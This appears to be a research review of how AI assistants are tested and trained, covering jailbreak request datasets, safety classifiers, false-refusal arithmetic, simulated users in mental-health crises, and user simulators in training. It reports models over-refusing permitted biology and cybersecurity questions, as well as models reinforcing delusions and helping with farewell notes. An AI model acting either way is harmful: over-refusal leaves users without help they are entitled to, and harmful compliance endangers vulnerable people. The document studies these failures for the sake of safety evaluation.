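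Models wrote the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench and most of the much larger WildJailbreak dataset. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) explains that GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests for WildJailbreak and as many harmless ones that resemble them. Models then turned these into 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled 10,166 real opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Software set aside the messages that were very probably harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. *WildTeaming at Scale* searched the real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat for hostile requests and kept about 16,850.

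The subjects of hostile requests differ by source. Among the 1,000 crowdworker attacks that reviewers labelled, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Most flagged messages in WildChat were sexual. Ganguli and colleagues found no crowdworker attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic staff found successful role-play attacks that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

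Model-written requests are often short and blunt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) assembled 250 harmful requests from public test sets, excluding any over 64 tokens, and they averaged 16 tokens. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that phrases such as "without getting caught" recur throughout AdvBench and HarmBench. By their measure, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to another. The amount of duplication depends on the measure and threshold. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) removed near-duplicates and still kept 360 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Models that refused the original requests did much worse on Golchin and Wetter's reworded versions.

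Golchin and Wetter assert that real attackers rarely write so bluntly, but they did not measure this. *WildTeaming at Scale* offers some evidence. GPT-4 counted an average of 6.3 tactics for getting round an assistant's rules in each real hostile request, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's crowdworker data and 3.9 to 4.7 in attacks from three automated methods. But the researchers kept only real requests that succeeded against a lightly trained model. This filter removed most blunt requests, so the average real hostile request probably uses fewer tactics than that.

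A serious request can also look like ordinary office work. WDBO, a US broadcaster, reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved making a virus more harmful. A filter for blunt wording could easily miss such a request.

There is less evidence about persistence. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers for four turns per attack, and most conversations had between one and four. ToxicChat contains only opening messages, and *WildTeaming at Scale* used only single-turn conversations, so neither can show how long a real attacker keeps trying. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found persistence across conversations, where 211 users sent one prompt copied from the internet 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each.

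Professional testers can be far more persistent than the crowdworkers of 2022. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one outside firm spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tests and sent more than 6,500 requests. For other tests, experts describe a hostile user's aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user over several turns. These simulated users help find failures, but their persistence comes from the experts' instructions.

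### How common are hostile requests?

In ToxicChat, 7.1% of messages were toxic and 1.75% were disguised attempts to obtain toxic content. The smaller figure is closer to the share of hostile requests, but it omits plainly worded requests for harmful help. Both figures come from messages to a new, anonymous chatbot in 2023, which many visitors probably wanted to provoke.

WildChat's rate of 6.05% is also uncertain because it relies on OpenAI's moderation software. Lin and colleagues found that this software caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in their test, so it may have missed many in WildChat too. A narrower measure is the seven most common copied prompts for getting round ChatGPT's rules, which appeared 9,845 times. If each was in a separate conversation, they account for just under 1% of WildChat. At most 1,297 of the dataset's 204,736 IP addresses, or 0.6%, sent them.

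Developers' recent reports count banned accounts but don't give the rate of hostile requests. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the company reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This nearly eightfold rise may not reflect more hostile requests, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from unsupported regions, and detection may have improved. The figures don't include the total number of accounts, and one banned account may have sent a single hostile request or thousands.

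Appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. People who think their ban was unfair are probably more likely to appeal, but some of them may not bother.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. Its case studies show what some determined attackers want, which a random sample of chats would probably miss. The cases include only attackers Anthropic caught, and they can't show how common such attackers are.

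### Training on one source, testing on another

A safety classifier is a model that flags harmful messages, often before the assistant answers. Researchers usually score classifiers by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on each of six older datasets, most of which did not come from conversations with chatbots, and tested each version on ToxicChat. The best version had an F1 of 51.6. A version trained on all six datasets scored 42.7 and caught only 5.1% of disguised requests. A version trained on part of ToxicChat itself scored 72.1 and caught 83.5%. That version had an advantage because its training data came from the same website and weeks as the test data, but its lead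 is too large to dismiss.

Later classifiers were trained on requests to assistants, but real messages remained difficult to classify. Rao and colleagues compared several of them on different test sets, including these two.

| Classifier | F1 on HarmBench | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 67.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 94.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 100 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 98.9 | 70.8 |

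Llama Guard 2 was much better than its predecessor on HarmBench and much worse on ToxicChat. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have missed the decline. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so a classifier cannot lose points there for flagging harmless messages. The two sets may also use different definitions of harmful.

Only 1,888 of the 86,759 items in WildGuard's training data were real requests from logs. When Rao and colleagues left these out, the F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. It fell by only 0.2 on WildGuard's own test set, whose prompts were written by models, so testing on that set alone would have missed the loss. Some of the real requests came from the same website as ToxicChat, which may have made them especially useful.

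Synthetic data is not always worse than real data. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with model-written versions of the same posts and found no significant difference in its results. But the model was rewriting real posts, so the finding may not hold for harmful requests that a model invents. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes most synthetic moderation prompts as too clean and explicit, so its generating model also works from existing text, imitating the length and tone of real and benchmark prompts.

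### Harmless requests that look hostile

*WildTeaming at Scale* also tested the effects of training on different parts of WildJailbreak. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples and added various kinds of safety data. The table shows how often the resulting assistants gave harmful answers to hostile requests and refused harmless ones.

| Safety data added | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Refusals, harmless disguised requests |
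|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests hardly helped the assistant with disguised ones. The reverse helped more, but the assistant still failed on about one in five direct requests. The assistant trained only on harmful requests was the safest against disguised attacks, but it had apparently learned to refuse the disguise itself, and it turned down more than half of the harmless requests that used one. Adding harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated these refusals.

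The assistant trained only on harmful requests refused 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than the 8.8% refused by the one trained on all four kinds. XSTest checks whether an assistant mistakes alarming words or a sensitive subject for harmful intent. The harmless requests in WildJailbreak check whether it makes the same mistake with disguised wording, so an assistant can pass one check and fail the other. But the disguised test requests came from the same method as the training data, so the assistants may do worse on disguises that real users invent.

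A developer also has to decide whether to judge the request or the answer. Mishra and colleagues sent about 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious, to seven open models, and only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. When four classifiers saw just the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. Mishra and colleagues count these blocks as lost helpfulness, but many of the safe exchanges were probably refusals of malicious prompts, and blocking those doesn't deprive an honest user of help. The prompts also come from test collections, so the 3.7% doesn't show how often models give harmful answers in real use.

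### One hostile request in a thousand

Even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber hostile ones. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hostile. It refuses 95% of the hostile requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares this example with a test in which half of 1,000 requests are hostile.

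| | Hostile requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Hostile share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 475 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 97.9% |
| Real use | 950 of 1,000 | 19,980 of 999,000 | 4.5% |

The assistant behaves identically in both cases. In the test, nearly every refusal is correct, but in use about 21 harmless requests are refused for every hostile one. If h is the hostile share of requests, r the refusal rate for hostile requests and f the rate for harmless ones, the hostile share of refusals is

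r · h / (r · h + f · (1 − h)).

When half of a test's requests are hostile (h = 0.5), the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, f, has little effect on the share of refusals that are correct. In real use, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095% for half of the refusals to be correct. The test's 500 harmless requests are too few to confirm a rate that low, because they would produce no false refusals about 62% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests with no refusals.

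*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives a similar reason why deployed classifiers often need to flag fewer than 1% of harmless messages. When set to flag exactly 1% of them, one classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe messages without reasoning and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. Even without reasoning, it would catch 400 hostile requests in the invented example and flag 9,990 harmless ones.

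Testers can avoid part of the problem by reporting the two rates separately, as Anthropic does. On its claude.ai website, Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help in 99.53% of responses to harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Applied to all 999,000 harmless requests in the example, the second rate would produce about 3,400 false refusals. But Anthropic's harmless test requests all concern sensitive subjects. If 5% of harmless requests in use were like them and the assistant never refused the others, there would be about 170 false refusals. The number therefore depends on the mix of harmless requests as well as the hostile share. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional classifiers it uses in production, which can also block harmless requests.

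### Why safety data should be unrepresentative

Developers have good reason to include a larger share of hostile requests in safety data than real users send. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about 10 hostile ones, too few for an assistant to learn from, and perhaps none of the most dangerous kind. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts similarly over-represent difficult cases.

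The WildJailbreak experiment shows that an assistant can be trained on a high share of hostile requests without refusing many harmless ones. For the assistant trained on all four kinds of request, one in five training examples was harmful, a far higher share than in any of the public logs. It still refused only 1.6% of harmless disguised requests, and it did about as well on general tests as the assistant trained without safety data. Refusals stayed low because the training data also included harmless requests with the same surface features as the harmful ones.

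The risk of severe harm can also justify many false refusals. In the invented example, refusing is worthwhile if the average harm prevented by refusing a hostile request is more than 21 times the harm done by refusing a harmless one. Refusing to write fake café reviews may not meet that standard, but refusing to help with a biological weapon clearly does.

Anthropic made this argument when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered them instead, which made each false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never switched models. Some users were affected far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the outside tester Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity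 questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges the many false alarms but argues that misuse could be catastrophic. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it on new data, which reduced the switches for biology questions by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity with the next release in September. Anthropic says the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure for how many more it misses.

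## Users in emotional distress

An assistant should refuse a hostile request, but a person in distress needs help even when the assistant should decline part of what they ask for. Conversations with people in distress are rare and private, and a bad answer can do serious harm, so researchers mostly test assistants on simulated users, whose troubles come from a written description called a persona.

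### Transluce's evaluation

*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) reports how 77 model variants responded to simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, released the models between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, created 157 simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases, and generated more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user find human support.

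The conversations contain more than a million messages. Each has about 20, half of them from the user, which makes about ten exchanges, compared with two or three in the average WildChat conversation. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each simulated user talked to each model about four times.

More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are less clear-cut and include helping with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide.

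Transluce used information about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make its simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce has published MHUsage, a dataset describing how real users of the two assistants chat about mental health. A second dataset, SimMH-Chat, contains the simulated conversations, judges' results, personas and scoring rules, so other researchers can check whether a persona resembles the people in MHUsage.

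Patterns protect users' privacy but limit what a simulator can learn, because they can show how often people do something but may not show what prompted it. Transluce also used the companies' data, along with human labelling and automated diagnostics, to validate its simulators. If it used the same patterns to improve the simulators and to check them, a good match is weaker evidence than a match with new data.

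The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they more often helped users find human support.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios adds that help and harm increasingly appear in the same answer. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the text they asked for. A judge that only checked for a crisis line number would pass that answer.

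Transluce could test the older models only through the developer API, because the companies had removed them from their chatbot apps. Those apps may have had safeguards that the API lacked, so the older models may have done better with the public than in the tests. For models that Transluce could test both ways, the apps were not generally safer, apart from banners that point to sources of help.

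### Rates on hard cases

The rates of 2% to 36% are shares of conversations with 157 invented people in crisis. Including fewer edge cases could have changed every rate, even with the same models. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model reinforces delusions among real users, or even among real users who have delusions.

The comparison between models is more reliable because all of them faced the same simulated users. A drop from around 75% to 36% or less is also too large to be explained by a few unusual personas. However, choosing hard cases can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes mental health tests built around cases that existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The old model looks worse on such a test than on a neutral set, so part of the new model's apparent gain comes from how the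 cases were chosen.

A focus on emergencies also leaves out most of what people want to talk about. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most evaluations have this focus, although people also ask about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else. OpenAI developed its benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover this wider range. A test made up only of crises would not reveal whether an assistant that handles them well is tiresome or alarmist with someone who has had a bad day at work.

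### How common is distress among real users?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence, each in two units.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
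| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because one message is enough to count a person. Someone who shows signs of mania in one of 50 messages counts as a user in the middle column, but only one of their 50 messages counts in the last. The two figures in the row on suicide also use different definitions, so they are not directly comparable. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results.

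ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the low 2025 rates still hold, about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the 700,000 resembled Transluce's edge cases and talked to the assistant about their beliefs at similar length, Transluce's 2% to 36% would mean that a model reinforces the delusions or mania of between 14,000 and 252,000 people a week. But many of them probably show milder signs, or mention a strange belief once while asking about something else.

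Figures for whole conversations depend heavily on the definition. In an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations described by Epocrates, a medical information service, 0.21% (about 1,300) involved an identifiable real person who wanted help with a psychological problem. When the same classifier counted any conversation with mental health content, whoever it concerned, the share rose to 4.90% (about 30,400). The wider definition could include a student's essay on depression, while the narrower one would exclude someone who describes their own symptoms as a friend's. Both figures are probably too low for private use, because people are less willing to share personal chats.

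Surveys count people rather than conversations, and give much higher numbers. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as have almost half of users with severe psychological distress. These figures are compatible with the very low ones from chat logs. Someone who has asked for coping advice once and for recipes a hundred times counts towards the third in the survey, but only one of their 101 conversations in the logs is about coping.

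A tester who wants to predict failures per conversation needs the share of conversations that involve distress, while a public health official may care more about the number of people in distress. Neither can get the figure they need from the share of distressed personas in a test. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, assigns fixed probabilities to different courses of a simulated crisis and states that these are not estimates of how common each course is.

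### Writing a crisis in advance

The designers of a test decide when a simulated user's distress becomes visible. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses conversations in which a delusion grows over 12 user turns. In turns 7 to 9, the user becomes more certain of the belief, withdraws from other people and treats the model as their only confidant. In turns 10 to 12, the user proposes to act on the belief and asks for help, directly in some versions and indirectly in others. The gradual build-up is meant to avoid triggering safeguards that would react to an obvious crisis. But every simulated user goes through these stages in the same order, whereas a real person might drop the belief for a week or mention the plan first.

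*Remembering Is Not Enough* simulates users who chat about ordinary matters for 30 sessions before a scripted crisis, adapted to each user's way of speaking, interrupts the conversation. By then the assistant has memories of the user that it could use. The crises come from earlier work on what people had actually told chatbots. Some simulated users later insist that they are well, to test whether the assistant accepts a recovery for which it has no evidence.

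Other tests vary what the person wants. Each simulated user in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) has both a psychiatric vulnerability and an aim for the conversation, so users with the same condition can make different requests.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the conversations in *DistressBench* (2026). They know how people describe a crisis to a professional, which may differ from how the same people describe it to a chatbot. The benchmark's creators collected no real crisis transcripts and say that it does not measure real-world harm. Its scoring also assumes that American crisis services are available, so a good score is weak evidence of safety in other countries.

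A longer conversation can make a model's responses more or less safe. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) studied how models respond to delusional beliefs after a long shared history. Some models became more dangerous because they treated the earlier conversation as a worldview to continue. Safer models used the established relationship to help the user, and admitted their earlier mistakes so that changing course would not feel like a betrayal. Short tests can therefore miss both the dangers and the strengths that appear in longer conversations.

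### Simulated users who open up too easily

People who seek support often reject advice or hold back. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for portraying mostly cooperative, "easy" help-seekers. Its own simulator is trained mainly on posts from Reddit support groups, where this resistance is more visible. But people who post there have already decided to describe their problem to strangers, so the most reticent people are probably missing.

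Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2026) also found that artificial users were often highly compliant when experts rated a chatbot for depression. The chatbot helps people plan activities that may improve their mood, and the users were especially compliant when it asked them to name activities they enjoy. Many people with depression find that question one of the hardest to answer. The chatbot did well on the procedural steps, but these sessions can't show whether it could carry them out with someone who answers "nothing really".

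*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in testing companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. If the simulated user answers every question frankly, a chatbot can score well by asking many questions, without giving the user a reason to trust it. The paper's simulator therefore keeps a list of things the user might reveal and releases them only as the chatbot earns the user's trust.

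| Level | What the companion has to do | Deepest thing the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Facts |
| 1 | Ask a relevant open question, or let the subject come up naturally | Facts |
| 2 | Reflect a feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to advice | Feelings |
| 3 | Keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
| 4 | Stay with a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

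Suppose a student writes "cant sleep again" and at first mentions only an exam. If the companion replies that the student seems to be dreading it, the student may admit to being ashamed of failing last year. After more replies like this, the student may reveal that they have left university and haven't told their parents. If the companion then lectures them about honesty, the level falls by one and the student becomes guarded, perhaps writing "whatever, its fine". The student can also keep the secret at level 4, because no level requires disclosure.

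A bland reply lowers any level above 1 to 1. At level 4, the companion loses three levels for a bland reply but only one for a lecture, although only the lecture makes the student guarded. It is an open question whether real people find a bland answer worse than a judgemental one.

Liu and colleagues had each simulated user talk to a good companion and to a bad one that touched on the user's sore points. A user scored 1 for sharing feelings only with the good companion, −1 for sharing them only with the bad one, and 0 otherwise. In English, users simulated by an untrained model averaged 0.14, so they shared feelings almost as readily with either companion. Training raised the average to 0.68. With the bad companion, users simulated by the untrained model revealed deep vulnerabilities in about a third of conversations, and those simulated by DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 19%, compared with 3%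 to 8% for simulators that withheld information properly.

The training data came from real conversations on a Chinese companion service and synthetic ones that followed the rules above. A simulator trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.61, and one trained only on real ones scored 0.08. Liu and colleagues explain that the real companion's behaviour was rated good in just 2.28% of the rated conversations, so the logs contain few examples of what people tell a good listener.

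Another explanation is that real people don't follow the rules. In 999 real conversations, people did share deep material more often after the companion had earned it, but how far the companion advanced through the levels did not reliably predict how deep the person eventually went. The link seemed clear when one model judged both sides of the conversation, but it shrank by more than two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the user and the companion were judged separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes tell a machine things more freely than they would tell a person, which the levels don't represent. A simulator that always withholds a confession until the companion has earned it may therefore misrepresent users who confide at the start.

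The simulator's messages also remained distinguishable from real ones. Five members of the project team saw part of a real conversation and two possible next messages, and mistook the simulator's message for the person's in 37.8% of 360 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. One obvious fault was length, as 53.5% of the user's messages in simulated conversations had eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% in real ones.

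Changing the simulator could distort either the scores of 12 companion systems or their order. When GPT-5.1, with written instructions, replaced the trained simulator, every system's score rose, by 0.521 points, but none moved more than two places in the ranking. This would have mattered little to a developer who only wanted to know which companion was best, but one who had set a minimum score for release might have approved a companion that should have failed. When the researchers trained the simulator without notes on what the companion had to do to earn each disclosure, no system's score changed detectably, but the largest move in the ranking was three places, compared with one when they reran the original simulator. Only one of the new simulators avoided both problems, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the benchmark's published ranking. But the published ranking came from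 a simulator of the same design, so the agreement shows that the design gives consistent results, not that it behaves like real users.

### Why researchers simulate people in crisis

There is a strong case for simulating users in distress, because comparing GPT-4o with a newer model on real users would mean leaving some people in crisis with the model more likely to reinforce a delusion. Transluce could run that comparison thousands of times with simulated users without putting anyone at risk.

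Using old conversations avoids new harm, but it still intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who confided in a chatbot while in distress may not want a researcher to read the conversation, and may be in no state to consent. Some people who say that a chatbot harmed them have shared their logs with researchers. These volunteers are valuable, but there are few of them, and they don't include people who never recognised what had happened to them.

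These protections make simulators less realistic for the people most at risk. Liu and colleagues removed all records of acute crises from their real conversations, a sensible precaution with sensitive logs, so their simulator never learned from a real user in acute crisis.

Clinicians can help identify simulated users who are unlike any real patient. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of an automated safety test called VERA-MH, clinicians rated how realistic the simulated users were as well as how safely the chatbots responded. Clinicians are less able to identify the kinds of people missing from the simulated set, especially those who never seek professional help.

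### Distress that doesn't look like distress

When a persona describes a user as suicidal or manic, the model playing that user is told this before the first message and may let it show, since role-played users tend to exaggerate feelings named in their instructions. In real use, the assistant isn't given this information, and the person may ask about a medicine's side effects, or for a poem about saying goodbye, without mentioning their condition.

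*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports on tests of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company that worked with clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to questions about suicide, but did worse when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. If simulated users are more explicit than real ones, tests that use them will consist largely of the cases assistants handle best, even when the persona is in a severe crisis.

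Designers can make simulated users indirect. Transluce found the problem with fiction in simulation, and *The Psychogenic Machine* tests something similar with its indirect requests. But designers can't write a form of indirectness that nobody has noticed yet. Data from real use only partly solves this, because a company has to recognise that a user is distressed before it can include the conversation in the patterns it shares. A distressed user whose messages look like an ordinary request for a short story would be missing from both the personas and the patterns.

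An assistant also can't treat every dark story as a warning sign. Most people who ask for one are presumably just writing fiction, so even a fairly accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, as with hostile requests. A gentle question hinders a novelist less than a refusal, so asking is justified more often than refusing.

To estimate how much distress is missing from the logs, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what people type. They could ask users how they are and compare their answers with their conversations. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) took a step in this direction by relating the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users to how they used AI. How people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude, so heavy use alone would be a poor way to find struggling users.

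## Training on simulated users, testing with people

A developer misled by a test with simulated users can repeat the test with people. An error in training is harder to correct because the assistant has already learned from many thousands of simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulator matters in training by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and asking people which copy's answers they preferred.

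### The training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. The simulator and the assistant hold a conversation of up to five exchanges about a goal that the assistant can't see. A model has summarised this goal from a real WildChat conversation.
2. The two judge models score the conversation, and the average of their scores is the reward, r.
3. After five conversations about the same goal, the training algorithm, GRPO, compares their rewards by calculating A = (r − mean) / standard deviation for each one. If A is positive, the assistant becomes more likely to write what it wrote in that conversation, and if A is negative, less likely.

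With rewards of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, the mean is 6.6, so training reinforces the last two conversations and discourages the other three. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. Suh and colleagues later paid each participant $10, and at that rate 100,000 conversations with people would cost $1 million.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever determines what happens after the learner acts. Here, that is mainly the user. The probability of a whole conversation is

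P(conversation) = ∏ P_user(uₜ | conversation so far) · P_assistant(aₜ | conversation so far, uₜ),

where uₜ is the user's message in exchange t and aₜ is the assistant's answer. Training changes only the second factor, but the first determines which situations the assistant gets to practise. If a simulated user almost always thanks the assistant and then asks for one clearly described change, the assistant gets thousands of chances to handle that reply and very few to handle "no the other one". It can then overfit, which means learning habits that earn high rewards with this simulator but don't help with anyone else.

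Suh and colleagues compared four simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Simulator | Opening message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Written by the simulator | Follow instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and save effort |
| Role-play with real openings | Taken from WildChat | Follow the same instructions |
| Role-play with personas | Taken from WildChat | Follow the same instructions or those for an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who goes off on tangents |
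| Trained simulator | Taken from WildChat | Learned from the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did |

An impatient persona could lower the reward even when the assistant answered well, so all five conversations in a group used the same persona to keep the comparison in step 3 fair.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read the piece. Two anonymous assistants then answered each of their messages side by side for at least five turns, and the participant picked the better answer to continue from.

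The assistant trained with the trained simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with basic role-play. The latter won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original (46.5% to 54.9%), so training with basic role-play may have helped a little, but the study found no clear benefit. Participants often described the answers of the assistant trained with basic role-play as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points, while those of the assistant trained with the trained simulator seemed more personal and attentive to context.

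Fine-tuning the simulator may not explain the whole difference, because conversations with the trained simulator also began with real messages, while those with basic role-play began with invented ones. Testing the assistants trained with the two other role-played users would have separated these effects, but Suh and colleagues didn't test those assistants with people.

### A larger difference on WildBench

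WildBench compares assistants on real conversations. Each assistant receives a conversation up to the user's last message and writes one answer. Three judge models that were not used in training checked each answer against a list of about 11 requirements, and the assistant whose answer met more of them won the comparison.

| Simulator used in training | Wins over original assistant | Requirements met, 3B assistant | Requirements met, 1.5B assistant |
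|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| Role-play with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% | 37.8% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% | 39.1% |
| Trained simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% | 42.9% |

The wins are for the assistant with 3 billion parameters, which met 7.9 percentage points more of the requirements with the trained simulator than with basic role-play, or roughly one more requirement per answer. Real opening messages account for about 3 of these points. The other 4.9 are the difference between the trained simulator and role-play that also began with real openings, so the later messages mattered too.

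Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once per simulator, so their error margins don't include random variation between training runs. However, the simulators ranked in the same order for both sizes of assistant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. WildBench may also favour the trained simulator somewhat, because the test conversations and the simulator's training data come from users of the same service.

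The trained simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. Their breakdown of the requirements supports this, since training with the trained simulator made answers clearer and more specific but did not significantly improve numerical accuracy or the correctness of code. The assistants were very small by 2026 standards. A much larger one may already handle vague follow-up messages well and so gain less from a realistic simulator.

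In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap with a similar procedure. Their 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played user and 40.6% after training with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat. Role-play thus produced over nine-tenths of the gain, compared with less than half for role-play with real openings in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. One possible reason is that Naous and colleagues rewarded every answer separately, which may leave less for a realistic user to add.

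Realistic data can also help without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant on real WildChat conversations, scoring only the next answer it wrote in each. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, almost the same as the assistant trained with the trained simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single answer to a real conversation. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the simulator scored slightly higher.

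### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from scaling up the model that role-plays users with personas. The assistant trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model as the user met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% for a newer model of the same size and 59.2% for a newer 32-billion-parameter model. A small benefit is possible, because the assistant trained with the largest model beat the one trained with the smaller new model in 53.3% of comparisons, just outside the margin of error.

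Trained simulators gained more from size than role-played ones did. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, though only the gain from 14 to 32 billion clearly exceeded the margin of error. Larger trained simulators also predicted real users' messages better. A larger role-played user may write more fluently without being more like a person.

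### Unfamiliar simulators

Testing each assistant with simulators it was not trained with can also reveal overfitting. Suh and colleagues did this for all their assistants and added a second trained simulator, which had learned from later WildChat conversations. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with trained simulator |
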